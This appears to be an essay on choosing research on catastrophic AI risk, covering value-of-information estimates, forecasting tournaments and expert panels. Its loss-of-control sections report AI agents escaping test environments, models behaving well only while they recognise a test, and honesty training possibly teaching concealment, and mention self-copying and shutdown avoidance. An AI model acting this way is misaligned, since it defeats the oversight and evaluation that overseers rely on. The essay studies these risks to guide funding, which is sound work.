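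None of these studies measured the chance of a global catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to get from one company's network into the systems that supply power, water or food to many countries, and keep them down long enough for large numbers of people to die. Willis and colleagues thought the outcome would depend more on how weak and connected those systems were than on any new ability AI gave the attacker. Research on how power grids fail could therefore reveal more about the catastrophic part of this risk than another network simulation.

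### Loss of human control

In 2024 Willis and colleagues called scenarios of AI takeover "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". The first step in the argument for those scenarios is that AI systems will sometimes act outside the limits people set for them. That step is no longer hypothetical. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed during 2026 that AI agents had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. The later steps may still be hypothetical, because entering a computer without permission does not show that an agent could resist a determined effort to shut it down, or that it would pursue a harmful goal for long enough to cause a catastrophe.

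In Lohn's terms, the evidence has raised Belief a little but left it far below Plausibility. Testing models before release could narrow that gap, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would misbehave in use. If the model passes a test that catches 90% of such models, with no false alarms, the probability falls to 2.4%. If half of the models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, a pass lowers the probability only to 12%, so a reviewer who didn't know about the problem would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

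The remedies are also poorly tested. Willis and colleagues cite early studies suggesting that training a model to be honest might make it better at hiding dishonesty. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord in which they agreed to monitor their models, set up a team to oversee the monitoring, pay for an independent assessment, and report to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that these commitments are voluntary and don't seem to go much further than what the leading companies already did.

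In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) tried to find out which laws and policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They questioned 24 American specialists in a Delphi study, which collects expert opinion over several rounds of questions. They describe the effectiveness of the measures as uncertain. A Delphi study can identify measures worth trying, but someone still has to try them to find out whether they work.

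### Gradual loss of human influence

Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher on RAND's 2024 assessment, has said he worries less about a sudden event than about small harms that worsen over time. In a RAND newsletter, he compares AI to climate change and calls AI a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives.

Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, and that more than half the population uses AI in some countries. But the number of users doesn't measure how much influence people have lost. It would include someone who asks AI to compare mortgages and may be making a better decision than before. It would also include a council that approves every AI recommendation unread and may have stopped making decisions at all.

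Much of the dispute here is what Stirling calls ambiguity, because people disagree about what would count as harm. One person may think a government that relies on AI advice is well run, while another may think voters no longer control it. Funding only more data on AI use would not resolve that disagreement. It might be more useful to ask people with opposing views to agree in advance on what they would accept as evidence of lost control.

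Nobody has tested a remedy at scale. The AI100 panel, an international group that reports on AI every five years, found that AI was changing billions of lives while the public had little say in it, according to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The panel was also pessimistic about international rules. It found that the safety talks held since 2023 had made no progress and that the resulting declarations had no legal force, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, a report on the study in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

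### Grading the four parts

The table uses Aven's three grades for the strength of knowledge. As before, the grades are judgements.

| | What AI can do now | Likelihood of a global catastrophe | Effect of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Moderate for novices, weak for experts | Weak | Moderate for general pandemic measures, weak for AI safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate, close to strong | Weak | Moderate |
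| Loss of control | Moderate for small failures, weak for large ones | Weak | Weak |
| Gradual loss of influence | Weak | Weak, and people dispute what counts | Weak |

The middle column is the same in every row, even though AISI and Hong and colleagues ran careful studies. Those studies measured what AI systems, or people using them, can do. The likelihood of a catastrophe also depends on who would want to cause one, how well others would defend themselves and how far the damage would spread. A funder who wants to improve the entries in that column should look for research on these other factors, but should expect some to be impossible to study, such as the intentions of a future leader in a nuclear crisis.

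### How far forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risks could persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. After four months, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

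By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on these questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave AI about a 9% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

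The experts, who were the more worried group, were less wrong about AI's progress, but this does not mean they were right about its danger. None of the 38 answers, including the one about a mathematics medal, shows how likely AI is to cause extinction.

An eightfold disagreement about the risk from AI doesn't always matter to a funder. In the work by Duffy described earlier, reducing catastrophic risk was roughly as good as distributing malaria nets when $1 billion lowered the risk by up to about 0.015 percentage points. To reach that level, $1 billion has to remove 0.5% of the risk from AI if that risk is 3%, or about 4% of it if the risk is 0.38%. Someone who thinks $1 billion would remove a tenth of the risk should fund the work on either estimate, and someone who thinks it would remove a thousandth should choose the nets. The disagreement affects the decision only if $1 billion would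 remove between 0.5% and 4% of the risk. Outside that range, it's better to study what reduces the risk than to study how large it is.

### More research, slower development or action now

Willis and colleagues recommended a larger federal research programme on catastrophic risks, partly to reduce uncertainty. In 2024 the simple case for including AI was that people had analysed it so little. That case has since weakened, as spending on AI safety has grown at least twentyfold from its 2020 level. It still applies to research on how well remedies against loss of control work, because the grade there is weak and a good result could redirect a great deal of money. It applies less to producing another estimate of the overall probability of doom.

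Others argue that no research programme can keep up unless development slows. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside companies, shared safety standards, and coordination between governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call. A campaign called Team Human, led by more than 60 online creators, wants an international agreement to slow down. RAND's 2024 list of remedies had already included a pause until safety protocols exist.

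Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspected that companies asking for an exemption from competition law were trying to protect their position. Amodei and Zuckerberg each run a company that the policy would affect, so their interests deserve the same scrutiny. Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI in medicine and science, and one company's slowdown may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

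A slowdown helps research only if somebody uses the time to do it. Anyone who proposes a slowdown should therefore be able to name the studies that would take place and the results that would end it. Otherwise, it's hard to tell a pause for research from a pause for its own sake, which may be defensible but needs a different argument.

A third view is that the extreme risks are too speculative to lead the research agenda. Its proponents can cite the optimiser's curse and the better evidence on cyberattacks and biology. Their argument supports spending more on mitigation in those two subjects, but it is weaker for research funding, because a subject with better evidence may have less left to discover. It could also lead funders to ignore a risk because it is hard to quantify, a danger Bostrom described. A staged programme on loss of control, starting with a small grant, would partly address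 both concerns.

The view that enough is known to act is most convincing for cyberattacks. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that his agency's advice to organisations was not new but had become more urgent. Taking old systems offline requires money and staff, but no further research on AI. Governments can also act to make research possible. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The delay was short and easy to reverse. For loss of control, acting on present knowledge would mean relying on measures whose effect nobody has established.

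### Results that arrive too late

A UN panel found in July 2026 that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026). Researchers have the same difficulty. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. AISI took five months to build a test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved on the first attempt.

The value-of-information method assumes that the result arrives before the decision. Under fast progress, a study can fail that condition in two ways: the decision may come first, or the result may describe a model that hardly anyone uses any more. Suppose the decision is equally likely to come at any moment, with an average wait of 12 months, and a result has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete every six months. These rates are invented. After *t* months, the share of a study's value that remains is

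e^(−*t*/12) × 2^(−*t*/6).

| Time until the study reports | Chance of reporting before the decision | Chance that the result still applies | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 71% | 55% |
| 6 months | 61% | 50% | 30% |
| 18 months | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| 18 months, with both processes at half speed | 47% | 35% | 17% |

The 18-month study has to be about 20 times as informative as the three-month one to be worth the same. If slower AI development doubled both the time before findings become obsolete and the time before the decision, the long study would keep six times as much of its value. This is the best argument for slowing development so that research can catch up, but it requires the decision to be delayed too. If a government must vote on a fixed date, slower development only helps by keeping the findings relevant for longer.

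Evidence that AI is dangerous lasts longer than evidence that it is safe. Findings that AI can't do something go out of date when a better model appears, and this has already happened to the reassuring part of the biology trial. A finding that AI can do something remains true for as long as attackers can obtain the model, although defenders may adapt. A reviewer who only counts the published studies on each side will miss this difference.

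Some research stays useful when new AI models come out. This includes reusable methods and facts about the world outside AI, such as how a power grid fails or how a virus spreads through a building. For example, a second trial would be quicker and better designed because it could build on Hong and colleagues' tasks, their scoring system and their discovery that beginners find molecular cloning much harder than experts expected. A funder could pay for the second trial in advance, with staff and a laboratory ready, and start it when an important new model is released.

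### An illustrative budget

Suppose a government has $100 million and three options. It can spend everything now on known measures, such as replacing insecure systems and stockpiling respirators, which would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 10 in a million. It can spend everything on a new way to keep control of AI agents, which has a 20% chance of working and would lower the chance of catastrophe by 40 in a million if it did, an average reduction of 8 in a million. Or it can pay $10 million for a three-month study of the control measure and then choose.

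The study gives a positive result 80% of the time if the measure works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result therefore has a 24% chance overall and raises the chance that the measure works to 67%. The government would then choose the control measure, and otherwise the known ones. With a result in hand, and before subtracting the cost of the study, the average reduction is

0.24 × 26.7 + 0.76 × 10 = 14.

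A three-month study has a 55% chance of arriving in time and still applying, on the invented rates above. If it doesn't, the government falls back on the known measures. Since 90% of the money is left, the average is

0.9 × (0.55 × 14 + 0.45 × 10) = 11.

Studying first is better than acting immediately by about 1 in a million. The calculation assumes that benefits are proportional to spending, that the two kinds of measure don't overlap, and that waiting three months does no harm. The table shows how much each input can change, with the others fixed, before another option becomes better.

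| Input | Assumed value | Studying first is best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the control measure works | 20% | 12% to 39% |
| Reduction if it works (per million) | 40 | 28 to 94 |
| Reduction from known measures (per million) | 10 | 4.2 to 14.5 |
| Chance of a false positive | 10% | Below 35% |
| Cost of the study | $10 million | Below $18 million |
| Chance that the result is in time and still applies | 55% | Above 28% |
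| Benefit lost by waiting | None | Below 9% |

Several of the ranges have both a lower and an upper limit. If the control measure has less than a 12% chance of working, the study is a poor use of money and the government should buy the known measures. If the chance is above 39%, the government should pay for the control measure at once rather than spend money and time on a study to confirm a choice it should make anyway.

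The advantage of studying first is also fragile. If the study took six months, its result would have a 30% chance of being usable, and studying first would be ahead by less than 0.1 in a million. Losing 1% of the benefit through delay would then make acting immediately the better choice. A slowdown that doubled both periods would restore the full advantage, because a six-month study would then be as timely as a three-month one is now. Even with that slowdown, an 18-month study would leave the government worse off than acting immediately.

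People who disagree about AI policy can find their positions in the table. Someone who considers the extreme risks too speculative will probably enter a low chance of success or a small reduction for the control measure. Someone who wants immediate action will enter a large benefit from known measures or a high cost of waiting. Those who want a slowdown expect few results to be usable at the present pace. If two of them fill in the table separately, they may find that most of their differences fall within the ranges and only one or two inputs put them on opposite sides of a limit.

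## Choosing which questions about AI risk to study

People disagree about nearly every input to estimates of AI risk, so a funder needs a way to find the few questions worth paying to answer. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would substantially change what one or both sides believe. Researchers have looked for cruxes about AI by interviewing experts one at a time and by bringing together people who disagree. Others have polled large panels about which dangers or policies matter most.

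### Interviewing experts

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a method they tested at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would change that probability a lot. They repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier event had happened, which produced a chain of warning signs.

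Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for what counts as a yes. For example, one expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, perhaps through a blacklist. This became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would have done any of several specific things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

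Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the 75 questions were, spending about a minute on each and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

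### Expected change in belief

A simple measure of how informative a question is would be the average shift in belief that its possible answers would cause, weighted by the chance of each answer. The table compares two invented questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 1% | 1.8% |
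| Chance of catastrophe before the answer | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Expected shift, in percentage points | 1.62 | 0.1 |

For question 1, the expected shift is

0.1 × (10 − 1.9) + 0.9 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.62.

If a question about AI risk has a small chance of an alarming answer and a large chance of a mildly reassuring one, each possibility contributes half of the expected size of the change in the risk estimate. They contribute equally because someone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

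McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistic for how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They calculated the average divergence between a forecaster's beliefs before and after learning the answer to a question, then divided it by the maximum possible, which is the effect of learning whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Question 1 removes about 12% of the uncertainty and question 2 about 0.03%. The ratio between them is about 400, compared with 16 under the simpler measure, because the divergence gives disproportionate weight to large shifts in belief.

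Dividing by the maximum allows comparisons between people whose initial estimates are far apart. The superforecasters began with an average probability of extinction of 0.25%, and the 11 experts who later rated some of the questions began with about 17%. In percentage points, almost anything would change the experts' estimates more than the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters' favourite question asked whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. It removed 6.3% of their uncertainty on average, but still scored well below question 1. Two of the popular questions, one about AI films and the other about language models playing chess, removed almost none.

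### How far to trust the result

With eight judges, one person could greatly affect the ranking. The question about AI locking people out scored highest for 2030, removing 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. One judge gave the event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, for a personal score of 25%. Without that judge, the average would have been about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. They also advise against putting much weight on the scores of individual questions.

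The questions from forecasting websites were also fairly easy to beat, because people there often choose questions they find interesting rather than ones whose answers would reveal much about extinction. The result shows that deliberately looking for informative questions helps, but a funder might get much of the same benefit from a few well-prepared conversations.

The first round of screening was also unreliable, at least for experts. Researchers who knew the experts' views well made quick judgements on their behalf. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which McCaslin and colleagues had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Better questions may therefore be among the 62 that never reached the full survey.

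People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if it happens, implies at least a 0.5% chance of extinction overall. Several forecasters gave overall figures below the minimum implied by their other answers, and had to revise them. Forecasters' beliefs also changed for unrelated reasons. In a later survey, two superforecasters had raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%, and the group's average had risen to 0.94%.

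The experts and superforecasters found different questions informative. The experts' top question was whether the world would reach 2070 without any AI system that was very capable and "aligned", meaning it reliably did what people intended. It removed 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty but 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The superforecasters became slightly less worried after a yes, perhaps because a world without aligned advanced AI might have no advanced AI at all. Only four to six experts answered each question, so these differences could be noise.

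### When a new belief changes no decision

The answer to a question can change a funder's beliefs a lot and still be of no use if it doesn't change the funder's decision. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk in the table above. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the answer to question 1 is yes and by 0.1 points if it is no. The best other use of the money would lower that chance by 0.05 points. The funder should pay for the programme in both cases, so the answer has no value for this decision, although it could raise the estimated risk more than fivefold.

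The answer becomes useful if the other option is worth between 0.1 and 1 point. If that option is worth 0.5 points, the funder would choose it without the answer but would switch after a yes. Switching gains 0.5 points and happens one time in ten, so the answer is worth 0.05 points.

Question 2 could be worth much more, even though it hardly affects the estimated risk. Say it asks which of two faults in AI training causes dangerous behaviour. Each fault has its own remedy, which halves the risk if that fault is the cause and otherwise does nothing. The funder can afford only one remedy. Without the answer, the better guess lowers the risk by an average of 0.5 points. With it, the funder always picks the right remedy, and the average is

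0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 points.

The answer is worth 0.45 points, nine times the value of question 1 in its more favourable case. Ranking questions by how much their answers would change beliefs would have put this one near the bottom. This method is most likely to undervalue questions about remedies, since their answers may barely change the overall probability of catastrophe.

Another drawback of many of the interview questions is that no study commissioned today could answer them. One example is whether AI will freeze a country's bank accounts by 2030. A research funder has to find a related question that research can answer sooner, such as how much control banks already give to automated systems and whether staff can overrule them.

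### Bringing opponents together

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The "concerned" group had 11 experts on the subject, and the "sceptical" group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

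Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change each side's views the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
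| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Neither side moved far, and many of those who did change their estimates said that the arguments in the project were not the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well. (One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out a point the concerned group had put first, that human survival requires many things to go right.)

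Disagreement about the next few years also explained little of the gap between the two groups. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would persuade them more than theory had, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. But the Institute expected even a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

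Nearly everyone expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for it to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought that a more intelligent species often wipes out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals.

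A commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that predicting a break with history takes an argument with more steps than predicting that things will carry on as before. Another agreed but said that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably weak, especially when its supporters would find it painful to give up. This is fair, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were mostly settled within two years, and they underestimated AI progress in the Institute's earlier tournament. Their doubt is therefore weaker evidence about AI in 2100 than it would be about next year's elections.

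It is not unusual for beliefs to change this little in an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group.

A single study is unlikely to end the dispute about AI, but the collaboration found work that both sides would value. The METR question is the best example, since a funder can pay for more and better tests of dangerous abilities. In contrast, the concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. A research programme designed by one group could therefore answer that group's questions thoroughly without changing the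 other group's views.

Small differences in wording can also reverse a question's effect on estimates of risk. The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI had locked many people out of their assets or their vote. But the concerned group in the collaboration lowered their estimates when they imagined AI accidents that killed many people, mainly because they expected such disasters to make governments act. One of the researchers, replying to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interviews, said the experts may have expected a weaker response to the lockouts, or the small sample may explain the difference. A funder who wants to study "warning shots" should therefore specify the event, and ask separately what it would reveal about AI and how people would react.

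### Polling large panels

Large panels can cover more subjects than interviews, but their organisers have mostly asked about dangers or policies rather than which studies to fund. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study held in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, who could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over five years, first if organisations continued as they were and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

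The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
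| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of the five means little because their average severities ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the margins of error on the chances of catastrophe overlap widely. The threshold was also far below a global catastrophe, since a country can lose $100 billion without endangering civilisation.

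The fall between the two columns gives a funder only weak evidence of tractability. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" efforts undefined, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they say they prioritised by perceived danger. Competition's figure drops by nearly three-fifths, compared with about two-fifths for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power, but competition may not be the most tractable of these risks.

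The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The order changed when everyone could choose their top concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th by severity but eighth among top concerns. The rating scale may also have favoured dangers that are easy to picture, such as an attack, over slow changes in society.

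The panel's disagreements could still help a funder choose research. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence might settle, from disputes about who should be responsible, which depend largely on values. A study of which companies depend on a single AI supplier could help with the first kind, but data alone would not determine how responsibility should be shared along a supply chain.

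Romanosky and colleagues asked their 24 American experts about 11 categories of law and policy as remedies. The experts considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They became more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

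These rankings combine a policy's desirability with its political feasibility, so a low rank doesn't show that the policy would fail if a government adopted it. The panel also answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents escaped their test environments and six companies signed the White House accord. A funder could use the results to choose a study of disclosure programmes that companies might adopt soon. Someone preparing for a change in political mood might instead study mandatory audits, because governments sometimes pass strict laws quickly after a disaster and would then need to know which kinds of audit work.

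The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) came closest to addressing what researchers should study. It followed an April 2025 conference in Singapore attended by AI scientists from rival countries, including the United States and China. The scientists sorted technical work into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also looked for topics where competitors would benefit from sharing results.

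The resulting list covers the field but doesn't estimate what more funding would achieve in each area. Large groups usually find it easier to agree on a long list than on what to leave out, so a topic's inclusion is weak evidence that it deserves money. The list is more useful to a funder planning an international project, because it shows which topics scientists from rival countries were willing to endorse together.

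### How selection goes wrong

A common mistake is to choose questions because the data are easy to collect. On the forecasting websites, 48% of the topic labels that McCaslin and colleagues gave to AI questions were for capabilities or investment and 7% were for harm caused by AI, compared with 36% and 20% for the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may be overvaluing capability and investment figures as signs of extinction risk. Convenient data can still be informative, though. The superforecasters' second most informative question for 2030 was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years. A proposal deserves suspicion when the applicants describe their measurements in detail but can't name anyone who would act differently because of the results.

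Some safety research mainly makes AI more capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new training method lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but brings dangerous systems forward by a month. If other safety research would have lowered the chance by 0.3 points during that month, the method does more harm than good. The clearest sign that research mainly adds capability is that a company would pay for it anyway to improve a product. This sign isn't conclusive, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also makes their models more useful. For instance, training models on human ratings was partly a safety project and became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. A reviewer can ask whether the method would make a model safer than an equally capable one trained without it.

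Publishing the results can also create a danger. A study of how AI could help someone make a weapon may tell a government what to defend against, but the same details could help an attacker. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* deals with cases in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone. If ten laboratories make the same hazardous discovery and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

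1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Like the optimiser's curse, this happens even if nobody is biased, because the laboratory that most underestimates the danger decides for all of them. Each laboratory can allow for this without consulting the others by assuming that its own view is too optimistic and publishing only if the benefits still seem to outweigh the harm.

Secrecy has drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check the work and defenders may not learn what to fix. A funder can often decide from the conclusion alone, while a smaller group of specialists checks the methods. A proposal is worrying if the researchers plan to publish everything by default and haven't considered who could misuse it. Before the work begins, they should agree on who will make decisions about publication, since nobody yet has a striking result to announce.

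Researchers who depend on AI developers may avoid questions that could embarrass those companies. Only a developer can provide access to a model before its release, and it can withdraw that access later. A reviewer can check for this problem by looking for a contract that lets the company block publication, or a programme in which no possible result would delay a product. Romanosky and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test systems responsibly. These would help researchers who study public models, but not those who need a company's permission to see an unreleased one.

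A foundation can have a similar influence. Open Philanthropy paid for both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants in the collaboration. This doesn't show that the foundation affected the results, but a different funder might have recommended experts who were worried for other reasons, which could have led to different cruxes. A funder can ask applicants which questions they dropped after talking to a developer or another sponsor, and why.
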